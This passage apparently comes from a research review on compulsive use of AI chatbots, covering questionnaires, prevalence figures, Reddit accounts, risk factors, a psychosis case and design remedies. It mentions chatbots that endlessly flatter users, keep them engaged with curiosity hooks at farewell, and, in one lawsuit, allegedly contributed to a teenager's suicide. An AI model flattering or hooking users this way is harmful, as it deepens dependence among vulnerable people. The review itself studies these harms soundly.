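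All three of those measurements came from the second survey, so the year between surveys doesn't establish which changed first. Depression that began during the year might have led a person to go out less, feel worse and talk to chatbots more. The study accounted for wellbeing at the start, but not for depression that began later.

The study also lost 63 per cent of its participants, many because they were no longer active on the recruitment website. Heavy users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely than others to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but such corrections can only use what the first survey measured. If the users who were struggling most dropped out, the small average effect would understate the harm to them.

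Another approach is a quasi-experiment, which compares groups that were not randomly assigned. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes one that used social-media data and reached the conclusion given in the title. This study has the same weakness, because people may start using a companion just as their lives are getting worse.

### Comfort now and loneliness later

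In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness straight afterwards about as well as talking to another person. This is some of the strongest evidence in favour of companion chatbots, but such quick relief could also bring people back through negative reinforcement.

A trial with university students suggests that the relief may not last. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that Dunn and her colleagues randomly assigned students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to a randomly chosen fellow student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if there is no other food but should not replace meals.

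These results may be compatible. A companion could ease loneliness for an hour without changing how lonely someone is from month to month. Kirk's participants similarly felt better briefly, but their health had not improved by the end. The brief effect may matter more for compulsive use, because immediate rewards strengthen a behaviour, whereas a lasting cure for loneliness would remove one reason to use a chatbot.

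### Unpredictability remains untested

None of these trials varied how predictable the chatbot's rewards were. They compared warm models with cold ones, voice with text, and chatbots with games, journals and people. In any of these comparisons, one group may have been pleased more often than another, but no team set out to control this.

Data from Kirk's trial could give a first indication of whether unpredictable rewards create attachment. Participants rated how engaging the chatbot was in almost every conversation, which produced about 37,500 ratings. Researchers could compare people who gave the same average rating but differed in consistency, such as one whose scores stayed between 68 and 72 and another whose scores ranged from 50 to 90. If unpredictable rewards do create attachment, the second person should have been sadder to lose the chatbot. This would be only a correlation, since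 a person with changeable moods might give more varied ratings and also become attached more easily.

Steering would also make it practical to run the experiment described earlier, comparing steady rewards with mixed ones of the same average value. One group could talk to a model with a fixed level of warmth, and another to a model whose warmth changed at random from day to day. Because people like moderately warm models more than very warm or very cold ones, the changing model would probably be less appealing on average. Researchers would have to adjust the fixed level until both groups gave their models the same average rating.

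## How compulsive chatbot use is measured, and whether it is an addiction

Researchers mostly use questionnaires to count compulsive users. Vasiliu found at least seven questionnaires for problematic chatbot use, each supported by only a few studies.

### Questionnaires borrowed from other technologies

Most of these questionnaires were adapted from measures of other behaviors. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that many researchers had adapted scales for addiction to social media, smartphones, mobile apps or computers. One study included seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale was developed from the criteria for internet gaming disorder in the DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual.

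People taking such a questionnaire rate how strongly they agree with each statement in a list. An eight-item scale that Vasiliu describes includes "If unable to use AI chatbots, I would feel anxious or uncomfortable", rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Researchers add up the ratings, and some treat everyone above a certain total as dependent or at risk.

The cut-off score for addiction risk can be fairly arbitrary. In *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 students, aiming to recruit frequent AI users. The students rated, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), statements about difficulty controlling their use, emotional dependence, social dependence and handing over mental work to AI. Totals could range from 16 to 80, and the researchers set the cut-off at 40. By this standard 91 students, or 38 per cent,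 were at risk: 71 mildly, 20 moderately and none severely.

The cut-off of 40 is only two points above the average student's score of 38. It equals an average rating of 2.5, which is below the middle of the scale. To check the cut-off, Hu and colleagues had a computer sort the scores into two clusters, which centred on about 32 and 53. The halfway point was 42, close to the cut-off. But this method always produces two clusters when researchers set it to find two, even if the scores are spread smoothly and there is no separate group of addicted students. No clinician interviewed the students to see whether those above 40 had a problem. The researchers say that their thresholds indicate relative risk and are not diagnoses.

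The at-risk students reported considerably more harm to their studies, social life, health, hobbies and mood. This supports the scale only modestly, because the same students answered the addiction and harm questions in one survey, and someone inclined to agree with gloomy statements would score high on both. The survey's definition of AI also included recommendation feeds, so a student who couldn't stop watching short videos could have scored as addicted to AI without ever using a chatbot.

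### When usefulness counts as a symptom

One scale that Dagnino's team examined includes the statements "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", and counts all three toward the same total. The first comes close to describing compulsive use, but someone could agree with the last simply because ChatGPT is quicker than a search engine.

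Suppose four of the sixteen statements on a scale like Hu's are about handing over mental work. A programmer who always uses an assistant for code rates each of these 5, for 20 points. If she rates the other twelve 2, the second-lowest rating, she gets 24 more. Her total of 44 puts her in the at-risk range, although she hardly ever has trouble stopping.

Feeling anxious without a chatbot is also an ambiguous sign of addiction. An employee who needs a chatbot to keep up with their workload has good reason to worry when it goes down, as they would if their email stopped working. A gambler has no such practical reason to feel restless away from the machines.

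Dagnino and colleagues also found scales whose labels don't match their contents. One has a part called "functional dependence" that mostly measures trust in the model's answers. Another, which several later studies adopted, covers feelings of vulnerability and the fear of becoming obsolete, so a person who is afraid of losing their job to AI might score high on it. One team compared scores on a dependence scale with scores for anxiety about AI, but the two sets of questions overlapped substantially, so some of the link it found must come from measuring the same thing twice.

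A more basic problem is circularity, because researchers who write their questions from a list of addiction symptoms will get answers that look like addiction symptoms. Many people would feel anxious without their best friend, think about that friend often and turn to them when upset, and nobody would call this an addiction. Vasiliu and Dagnino's team warn that researchers who use the borrowed scales are assuming what they ought to test. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the social-media questionnaires, some of which were directly adapted for chatbots.

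### Why prevalence estimates range from 17 to 76 per cent

The next table combines Hu's result with two studies that Vasiliu cites and one from *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*.

| People surveyed | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5,057 Chinese adolescents, average age 13 | AI dependence, on five items adapted from a smartphone scale | 17.1% |
| 3,843 adolescents in the same study, a semester later | The same | 24.2% |
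| 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe | Addictive patterns of use | 32.7% |
| 241 Chinese university students | At least a mild risk of problematic use | 37.8% |
| 1,000 chatbot users | Light to moderate dependence | 76% |

These figures differ partly because the studies counted different things and looked at different people. The highest figure includes light dependence, and leaving out the mild cases in Hu's survey would cut its figure from 38 to 8 per cent. Over half of the studies in Dagnino's review used students, who can use chatbots for their essays, and almost half took place in China. The rise among the Chinese adolescents is also hard to interpret, because over a thousand fewer took part in the second survey and AI tools were spreading quickly at the time.

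Vasiliu also reports that 65.8 per cent of participants in the Zimbabwean survey had tried and failed to use AI less. If this refers to the whole sample, twice as many people had failed to cut down as showed addictive patterns. The figure is also far above the 4.9 per cent of people in the Swedish survey who had often tried and failed to use social media less. The wording probably matters a great deal, since a single failed attempt is much more common than frequent failure.

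Even a fairly accurate questionnaire can greatly exaggerate how common a rare problem is. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 users are compulsive, and that a questionnaire correctly flags 18 of them but also flags a fifth of everyone else, or 196 people. A study using this questionnaire would report a prevalence of 21 per cent when the true figure is 2 per cent, and only one flagged person in twelve would have the problem. These error rates are invented and the real ones are unknown, so nobody can tell from the published figures how many people use chatbots compulsively.

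### What people who call themselves addicted describe

Researchers can instead start with people who already believe they have a problem. For *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, presented at the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Shen, Yoon and three colleagues searched 14 Reddit communities for posts from ChatGPT's launch to April 2025. They kept 334 posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use, 197 of which mentioned symptoms.

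| Symptom | Entries | Share of the 197 | Share of all 334 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with the chatbot | 109 | 55.3% | 32.6% |
| Conflict with other parts of life | 63 | 32.0% | 18.9% |
| Trouble managing emotions | 47 | 23.9% | 14.1% |
| Relapse, or failure to cut down | 45 | 22.8% | 13.5% |
| Withdrawal | 38 | 19.3% | 11.4% |
| Using the chatbot to change one's mood | 28 | 14.2% | 8.4% |
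| Changes in thinking, such as poorer writing | 24 | 12.2% | 7.2% |

Several of these match Griffiths's components of addiction, but fewer people mentioned conflict and relapse than preoccupation, which is a weaker sign of compulsive use. However, people posting on Reddit may leave out symptoms that an interviewer would ask about. Someone who wrote only about thinking of their characters all day may also have tried repeatedly to quit.

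Some of the accounts, if accurate, describe compulsive use and not just enthusiasm. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again, and felt physical pain in their chest when they did anything else. Another stayed up with chatbots until the early morning even though they had work a few hours later, and stopped writing the fan fiction they used to enjoy.

Shen and colleagues sorted 224 of the entries into three types. The largest is escapist roleplay (125 entries), in which people become immersed in fictional worlds that they create with the chatbot. Many of them already daydreamed so much that it interfered with their lives. In the second type, the pseudosocial companion (86 entries), people become attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, often because they are lonely. In the third, the epistemic rabbit hole (13 entries), people ask question after question and tell themselves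 that they are being productive. One of them noticed a headache and brain fog, which years of gaming had never given them.

Shen's team did not find tolerance in its usual sense, where a person needs more and more time for the same effect. A few people mentioned spending longer with chatbots, but it was more common to open additional conversations or use chatbots for more purposes. The team suggest that this broadening is a form of tolerance. That stretches the term considerably, because people also find more uses for a tool when they discover it is useful. The lack of ordinary tolerance doesn't rule out an addiction, since the ICD-11 doesn't require tolerance.

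### Getting exactly what they asked for

Shen's team name their central finding after the wish-granting genie. Across the three types, people described being able to get exactly what they wanted, on any subject, just by typing a request. One person had built what the researchers paraphrase as "a fantasy world that was absolutely perfect", with no problems and everything under the person's control. Another, who had low self-esteem, got hooked on being "complimented endlessly".

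The paper's appendix lists nine design features that people held responsible. In the roughly 93 entries that fell into one of the three types and named a feature, customisation came up 32 times, the chatbot's limitless nature 27 times and its agreeableness 18 times. The list also includes constant availability and instant replies, but not unpredictability.

This omission is informative because the team was well placed to notice complaints about unpredictable replies. Shen and Yoon had proposed a year earlier that such replies make chatbots addictive, and their team used that work to guide the coding of design features. The closest complaint came from a person in the rabbit-hole group, who blamed "the variety of new responses you can get". Variety is related to unpredictability, but someone can enjoy a constant supply of new material even if they are always sure it will be good.

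Users may not know what drives them. Someone who keeps regenerating a reply might say they want the scene to be just right. That would make it sound as if they get exactly what they want, even if most of the attempts had failed. Users' accounts are still better evidence for reliable rewards than for intermittent ones like a slot machine's, but they can't settle the question.

Hu's paper mixes up the two explanations. It attributes dependence to the "immediacy and predictability" of AI feedback in one passage, but compares chatbots' often unpredictable responses to variable-ratio reinforcement in another. The questionnaire did not measure either.

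### What helped people stop

Seventy-nine of the Reddit entries included a rating of how well some way of cutting down worked. The most common way was to break the habit, for example by deleting the app. It helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. One person repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account but still could not stop.

Replacing the chatbot with another activity seemed to work better for people who used it for roleplay. Of 19 entries about hobbies or similar outlets, such as writing, drawing or roleplaying with other people, 18 called them helpful. One user advised others to choose a hobby that suited their characters, such as cooking if the characters were chefs. Spending time with real people helped all four companion users who rated it and none of the three roleplay users. This makes sense if the companion users wanted company and the roleplay users wanted a story, but seven people are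 far too few to establish it.

All these results come from people who chose to write about addiction, often in communities devoted to it. The researchers found them by searching for words like "addiction" and "hooked", and included only the most popular comments under each post. People who quit easily may never have written about it, and those who could not quit may have been too ashamed to. The coders had backgrounds in computing and could not check diagnoses or how many hours users actually spent. The study is good evidence of what compulsive chatbot use can be like, but it can't be used to estimate how common it is.

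### The dispute over the word addiction

The best-known critics, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), point out in *People are not becoming "AIholic"* that new technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics, and that at least four ChatGPT addiction scales were modelled on the criteria for drug and alcohol disorders. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and difficulty functioning, which research on chatbots had not provided. They worry that the label will lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools. The later review that Dolan reported on reached a similar conclusion.

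In reply to this criticism, Shen and colleagues accept that researchers should not turn everyday behaviour into illness, but argue that ignoring real problems is also harmful. They offer accounts of conflict and relapse, taken from anonymous posts, as the missing evidence. These accounts counter the claim that nobody suffers any harm, though the critics did not quite claim that. They are a weaker response to the critics' demand for robust evidence, because anonymous posts cannot establish impairment or its cause.

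*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* defends the addiction view on different grounds, arguing that chatbots share several features with established behavioural addictions, including constant availability, rapid personal feedback and little social risk. These features may well encourage heavy use, and they explain how an addiction might develop, but they do not show that one has developed. Most people with a well-stocked fridge, for example, always have food available but do not eat compulsively.

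Some of the disagreement is about whether the compulsive use or the distress came first. A depressed person who talks to a chatbot all night may have an addiction that makes the depression worse, or may have depression that would lead to some other escape without the chatbot. Vasiliu thinks that problematic use may be a way of coping with distress rather than a disorder in its own right. If so, a clinician would do better to treat the depression than to take away the phone. In either case, the person can't stop and is suffering, whether or not the use is called an addiction.

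### No diagnosis so far

Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, includes chatbot addiction. The ICD-11 recognises gaming disorder, but the DSM-5-TR, which recognises gambling disorder, lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs more study.

A future diagnosis for chatbots could depend heavily on which manual it followed. The DSM's proposal for gaming requires any five of nine criteria within twelve months. A person could meet five through preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, escapism and lying about their hours, without losing control or suffering any serious loss. That person would not meet the ICD-11 definition, which requires both impaired control and continued gaming despite harm. Vasiliu's tentative criteria for chatbots are closer to the ICD-11's: loss of control, impaired functioning, emotional reliance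 on the chatbot, and continued use despite knowing the consequences.

*Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025), a commentary in Psychiatric Times, compares AI companies to drug cartels but still calls it "far too early" to add chatbot addiction to either diagnostic manual, because there are so few systematic studies. It recommends that clinicians ask about chatbot use when a patient's symptoms appear or get worse, which is sensible whether or not compulsive use counts as an addiction.

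### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful study would begin with a random sample of chatbot users rather than students or Reddit posters. Clinicians who did not know the participants' questionnaire scores would interview them about failed attempts to stop and about harm to their work, sleep and relationships. Records from the apps could show whether people who said they had quit really had. Comparing the scores with these findings would show whether many high scorers had lost control and were suffering for it, or whether most were living normally, as the scales' critics argue.

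Researchers would then need to interview the same people again, ideally after a year, to see whether the problem lasts. In Hu's study, 25 of 30 at-risk students had returned to the normal range after a six-month exercise programme, and their average score had fallen from 49 to 35. The study had no comparison group, so the improvement may have come from the exercise or from the end of a busy term. People picked for their high scores also tend to score lower the next time, whatever happens in between. A problem that usually disappears within months would be hard to call a disorder, although it could still do damage while it lasted.

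Behaviour can provide evidence that does not depend on how a questionnaire is worded. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* mentions an experiment in Bogotá in which young adults, under certain conditions, valued the use of AI tools more than money. This shows how much they wanted the tools, but not that they wanted to stop and couldn't. Offering chatbot users time limits, as Allcott and colleagues did with social-media users, would test this more directly. Users who paid for a limit, kept trying to get around it and then asked for it to be restored would show a loss of control.

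## Why some users are more vulnerable

Most people who use chatbots don't use them compulsively, so the product alone cannot explain who loses control. Knowing who is most at risk would also help to show what causes compulsive use. If the cause is unpredictable rewards, the people at greatest risk should resemble those who develop problems with slot machines, whereas if it is reliable comfort, they should be people who lack comfort. The evidence so far favours comfort, but partly because researchers have mostly looked for traits linked to a lack of it.

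### Impulsivity and past gambling

Some people respond more strongly to rewards or find urges harder to resist. Impulsivity, the tendency to act without weighing the consequences, is a well-established risk factor for gambling disorder. It is also common in people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who tend to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. A chatbot that answers within seconds might particularly appeal to them.

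It is plausible that impulsivity and ADHD make people more vulnerable to compulsive chatbot use, but there is hardly any direct evidence from chatbot users. The main surveys of attachment and self-esteem measured neither impulsivity nor ADHD. Some users mention ADHD when they write about their chatbot use, but these accounts don't show whether people with ADHD are more likely to have a problem.

No published study appears to have examined chatbot use among people with gambling problems. Researchers could compare them with lonely people who don't gamble, and record how often each group tried and failed to use chatbots less. If intermittent rewards drive compulsive chatbot use as they do with slot machines, the gamblers should have more trouble, especially with features such as regenerated replies and card draws. That result would still need careful interpretation, because many problem gamblers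 are also depressed and might want comfort from a chatbot for the same reasons as anyone else.

### Teenagers

Adolescents are still developing self-control, and they care a great deal about acceptance and romance. This might make them vulnerable to companion chatbots, because they find it harder to stop and want more of what the chatbots offer.

The most detailed accounts come from *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 318 posts on a Character.AI forum by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. In 60 of the posts (19 per cent), the writer was frustrated with their own use, often because they wanted to stop and couldn't. Forty posts described putting the app ahead of everything else, and 15 described quitting and then going back. One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time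 in a week, or nearly 13 hours a day. Another had skipped classes to use the app.

When these teenagers explained why they had started, they mentioned coping with distress, loneliness or poor mental health 76 times, and creativity or boredom 18 times. This suggests that seeking relief was a more common motive than seeking entertainment, at least among those who later worried about their use.

Like Shen's team, Namvarpour and colleagues found the posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "unhealthy", so the percentages don't apply to teenagers in general. They also had no adult comparison group, so the study cannot show that teenagers are more likely than adults to use chatbots compulsively.

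### A greater need for comfort

A reassuring message may be more rewarding to someone who badly needs reassurance, just as grain is more rewarding to a hungry pigeon. People with attachment anxiety, a persistent fear that others will reject or abandon them, have a strong need for reassurance.

*Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Heng and Zhang, 2025) surveyed 504 Chinese chatbot users, most of them young adults. (The abstract gives fifty-four, evidently a misprint.) The correlation between attachment anxiety and problematic use was 0.475 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), which is fairly strong for a personality trait.

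Emotional attachment to the chatbot correlated much more strongly with problematic use, at about 0.80. Heng and Zhang propose that anxious people become attached to a chatbot and then come to depend on it. But the correlation may be this high partly because the two measures include overlapping questions.

Li, Ngo and colleagues at the University of Washington surveyed 168 ChatGPT users and collected 19,930 messages from participants' ChatGPT histories. Users with more attachment anxiety engaged with ChatGPT more emotionally, trusted it more and were more likely to adopt its suggestions about how to behave. Those who tend to avoid closeness trusted it less. These findings suggest that attachment anxiety affects how people use general-purpose assistants as well as companion chatbots, though none of the behaviours amounts to compulsive use.

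Low self-esteem has a similar correlation with problematic use. In *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use*, Yao, Qi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 563 adults, whom they recruited online and asked to share the survey with others. People with lower self-esteem tended to report more problems (a correlation of −0.453). Yao and colleagues estimated that social anxiety accounted for about 16 per cent of this link, the wish to escape from troubles for 11 per cent, absorption in the conversation for 7 per cent, and escapism that led to absorption for 5 per cent. None of these accounted for the remaining 61 per cent.

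That calculation assumes that low self-esteem comes first and problematic use last. The survey measured everything at once, so the order could be reversed. Someone who keeps failing to cut down may start to think less of themselves.

The evidence on depression and loneliness has the same weakness. Vasiliu cites a survey of 1,040 Taiwanese adults in which people with more symptoms of depression scored higher on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* reports repeated links with loneliness, social anxiety and rumination. The evidence on loneliness is somewhat stronger, because isolation tended to precede social use of chatbots in the year-long survey Hedrih describes.

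### Treating a chatbot as a person

Comfort from a chatbot may mean more to people who see it as something like a person. Psychologists call this tendency anthropomorphism, and Heng and Zhang measured it with statements such as "I think AI is alive". It correlated with problematic use at 0.68, more strongly than attachment anxiety did.

Attachment anxiety also seemed to be more strongly linked to problematic use among people who tend to see AI as human. Heng and Zhang report no significant link among people who were unlikely to see AI this way, but that result leaves out any effect that runs through emotional attachment to the chatbot, which is the main route they propose. With that route included, their figures imply that each extra point of attachment anxiety went with about 0.10 points more problematic use among people low in anthropomorphism, and 0.42 points more among people high in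 it. All three scales run from 1 to 5. The link may therefore be weaker, but still present, among people who are unlikely to see AI as human.

In the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, people who thought of an AI as warm, trustworthy or sentient tended to report more problematic use. They may still have understood what a chatbot is. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classed as probably written by teenagers or relevant to them. Many of the writers knew that their companion was artificial and still felt guilt, obligation or grief. Reminding such users that they are talking to a machine may therefore do little.

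Absorption in fantasy could make someone vulnerable even if they never think of the chatbot as a person. Yao and colleagues asked whether people became "absorbed intently" while using chatbots, an experience that resembles the "zone" of machine gamblers. Absorption correlated with problematic use at 0.455, almost exactly as strongly as low self-esteem did, and the wish to escape correlated at 0.450.

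Maladaptive daydreaming is an extreme and disruptive form of fantasising. Many roleplay users described it in the Reddit study by Shen and colleagues. A chatbot can keep such a fantasy going by supplying the other characters' lines. But the evidence is mainly these users' accounts. To show that maladaptive daydreaming raises the risk of compulsive use, a survey would have to measure it before people started using chatbots.

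### Having little else to turn to

People who have few friends, no job or a long illness may have fewer other rewards that compete with a chatbot. The best evidence on this concerns social contacts.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Only 12 per cent chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51 per cent used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot.

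People with fewer close contacts were slightly more likely to use the app mainly for companionship. A social network one standard deviation smaller than average was associated with an increase of about 3 percentage points in that likelihood. These users were also slightly more willing to confide in a chatbot.

People who used the app mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, and the gap was wider among those who confided more. Among people who confided an average amount, companionship users scored 0.28 lower on the study's wellbeing measure. The estimated gap was 0.66 among people who confided much more than average (one standard deviation), and there was no clear gap among those who confided much less.

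Confiding in a chatbot might do harm, perhaps by replacing a conversation with someone who could help, but people in crisis also have more to confide. Suicidal thoughts came up in 18 per cent of the highly personal conversations, which suggests that some users were already in serious trouble. The effect of confiding was also weaker, and not statistically significant, when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship users from their own descriptions instead of their stated main purpose.

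In the study, intense use was associated with higher wellbeing overall, and more strongly among people with small social networks than among people with large ones (about 0.36 at one standard deviation below the average network size, compared with 0.14 at one above). Companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing, but by a similar amount whatever the size of a person's network. Isolated users were worse off mainly because people with fewer contacts tend to have lower wellbeing anyway. These estimates do not support the claim in Stanford HAI's article about the study that intense use was associated with poor wellbeing among people with small networks.

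In a paper described in SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), Zhang Qiyang and two colleagues in Singapore argue that AI companions could deepen social inequality because the people who most need human support are also the most exposed to harm. The Stanford survey supports part of this argument, since isolated people were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. But it found no sign that seeking companionship this way was linked to a larger drop in their wellbeing.

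None of these results measures compulsive use. The closest evidence comes from the year-long follow-up of Character.AI users. Zhang and colleagues found that people who began by using the app mainly for companionship later made it a bigger part of their daily lives, by 0.40 standard deviations after adjusting for how big a part it played at the start.

Chatbots may also reduce competing rewards, such as time with other people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness and led people to spend more time with others.

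Few studies have tested whether unemployment or illness makes users more vulnerable. Yao's survey of 563 people had only five in the category that included the unemployed, far too few for a comparison.

### Comparison with gambling and social media

The next table compares the evidence from chatbot users with what researchers know about gambling and social media. The correlations are with scores for problematic use.

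| Risk factor | Already linked with problems in | Evidence from chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsivity, ADHD | Gambling, social media | Hardly any |
| Youth | Gambling, social media | Many accounts, but no good comparison with adults |
| Depression | Gambling, social media | Positive correlation in surveys |
| Low self-esteem | Social media | Correlation of 0.45 (Yao and colleagues) |
| Social anxiety | Social media | Correlation of 0.45 (Yao and colleagues) |
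| Attachment anxiety | Social media | Correlation of 0.48 (Heng and Zhang) |
| Anthropomorphism | Seldom considered | Correlation of 0.68 (Heng and Zhang) |
| Unemployment | Gambling | Untested |
| A past gambling problem | Gambling | Untested |

The best-supported risk factors for compulsive chatbot use resemble those for social media more than those for gambling. For example, *Insecure attachment and problematic social media use* (Zeng and Huang, 2026) examines social anxiety as a link between insecure attachment and social media problems, and Yao's team examines self-esteem in a similar role for chatbots.

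This resemblance may partly come from the methods. Yao's team adapted their measure of problematic chatbot use from the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale and chose traits that earlier research had linked to social media, games and smartphones. A team starting from gambling research would have measured impulsivity and might have found a strong link with that too. The table is therefore only weak evidence that chatbots attract people through comfort rather than chance.

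Being male is a well-known risk factor for gambling disorder, but the evidence for chatbots is mixed. Men scored higher than women in the Taiwanese survey that Vasiliu cites, while men and women in the Character.AI survey used the app with similar intensity. Among the adults in the Character.AI survey, older people used the app somewhat more intensively than younger people, which complicates the worry about teenagers.

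### When vulnerable users benefit

The people who seem most at risk may also have the most to gain. People afraid to tell a friend about a problem may be able to tell a chatbot, and some may then find it easier to tell the friend. In the posts that Namvarpour, Chang and Razi analysed, users described dependence, but also comfort, the freedom to explore their identity and practice for difficult relationships. One teenager in the earlier study, who had left school at 15 and seen many therapists without success, wrote that "everything changed" after finding Character.AI.

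Other research supports some of these accounts. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* cites a study in which talking to a social chatbot eased loneliness and social anxiety. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues cite research that found short-term improvements in mood and some evidence that chatbots had helped prevent suicide. They add that therapy chatbots can have good results, though these chatbots differ from apps designed for entertainment or companionship.

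A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening does not necessarily have a problem. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can mean casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or heavy reliance on the chatbot to manage emotions. An older widower who enjoys an hour of conversation and then phones his daughter is in a different position from one who no longer answers her calls. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* also warns against assuming that a human-like chatbot is harmful.

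### Psychosis and suicide

In rare cases, heavy chatbot use has preceded a psychiatric crisis. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Tamás Treuer and Adrienne Incze describe a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history who became psychotic, losing touch with reality. About a year earlier, she had started using a chatbot for emotional support. Her two-year-old was often ill, she was under pressure to return to a demanding job, and she felt that her husband was distant.

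Her use grew over months to several hours a day, often late at night. At first it improved her mood. Then the replies began to seem so close to what she wished her husband would say that she concluded he was secretly writing them. Later she felt that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them. Her doctors treated her with antipsychotic medication and psychotherapy, helped her sleep and had her use the chatbot less. Her symptoms faded over the following weeks.

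She found the chatbot consistently attentive, unlike her husband, so her growing reliance on it fits a pattern of dependable comfort much better than one of unpredictable reward. The case also shows that such an illness can develop alongside heavy chatbot use in someone with no earlier diagnosis, which gives doctors a reason to ask patients about chatbot use and sleep.

The case cannot show that the chatbot caused the psychosis, as Treuer and Incze say themselves. Months of poor sleep and stress might have been enough to cause it, or the early stages of the illness might have drawn the patient to the chatbot. Her recovery doesn't settle the question either, because her doctors changed several things at once.

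A single case also cannot show how common the problem is. Vasiliu cites an estimate of 987 million chatbot users worldwide. If two in every 10,000 people developed psychosis in a given year (an illustrative figure), nearly 200,000 of those users would do so even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them would have been using a chatbot heavily just beforehand. To find out whether chatbots add to the risk, researchers would have to compare people who had just developed psychosis with similar people who had not, and see whether their earlier chatbot use differed.

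The same caution applies to suicide. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* discusses a family's lawsuit against Character.AI after their teenager reportedly died by suicide. The teenager had formed an emotional relationship with a chatbot, and the article suggests that the chatbot's engaging design and weak safeguards may have contributed to the death. A court can examine the messages in one case far more closely than a survey could, but its findings would not show how often chatbots contribute to suicides or prevent them. A chatbot that responds badly to a suicidal person is dangerous even if that person does not use it compulsively.

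### Why risk factors predict individuals poorly

Even the strongest of these risk factors, attachment anxiety, predicts an individual's problematic use poorly. In Heng and Zhang's survey, the average score for problematic use was 2.1 out of 5, and the correlation between attachment anxiety and problematic use was 0.475. That implies an average score of about 2.6 for people whose attachment anxiety is one standard deviation above the mean, but roughly a third of them would still score below 1.7 or above 3.5. Knowing someone's attachment anxiety narrows the likely range of their score by only about 12 per cent.

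Predicting who will use chatbots compulsively is even harder when few people do. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 users have low self-esteem, and that 10 of them use chatbots compulsively, compared with 10 of the other 750. The risk is then three times as high for people with low self-esteem, at 4 per cent compared with 1.3 per cent. But a warning aimed only at them would be unnecessary for 240 of the 250 and would miss half of the compulsive users.

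Risk factors overlap, so combining several improves predictions of who is vulnerable by less than their separate effects suggest. Someone with low self-esteem is also more likely to be socially anxious, so knowing about the anxiety as well adds less information than it would alone. In the Character.AI survey, social network size, sex, age, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in who used the app mainly for companionship.

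Records of behaviour are also imperfect predictors of who will have a problem. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field* describes a study that trained two algorithms on the betting and deposits of online casino players to predict who would report a gambling problem. Given one player with a problem and one without, the better algorithm would rank the player with the problem as riskier 73 per cent of the time and the other algorithm 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If months of betting records identify problem gamblers only this well, a short personality questionnaire is unlikely to do much better for chatbot users. Asking people whether they have repeatedly tried and failed to cut down would be more direct.

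## Design changes and rules meant to reduce the risk

The best remedy for compulsive chatbot use depends on its cause. More consistent replies should help if unpredictable rewards are responsible, but more consistent approval could make the problem worse if people return because the chatbot almost always gives them approval. Some safeguards, such as time limits, work the same way whatever draws the user back.

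### Matching remedies to causes

The table pairs the main design changes with the mechanism each one targets and the closest available test.

| Design change | What it acts on | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| No random card draws, fewer regenerated replies | Rewards on a random-ratio schedule | None |
| Break reminders | Conversations with no natural stopping point | Pop-up messages on a gambling site, which few players obeyed |
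| Limits that users set in advance | Failure to keep to one's own plans | Optional limits on social-media apps, which cut use by 16% |
| Displays of time and money spent | Losing track, especially with virtual currency | None with chatbots |
| A plain farewell | Curiosity or guilt at leaving | People stayed 16 seconds after one, compared with 98 after a curiosity hook |
| Notifications off or in batches | Prompts to return | Batches helped phone users, but having none made them more anxious |
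| Less flattery and simulated emotion | Reliable approval and attachment | Users of colder models were less sad at parting |
| Training on long-term approval | A bias towards replies that please at once | None that measured users' habits |

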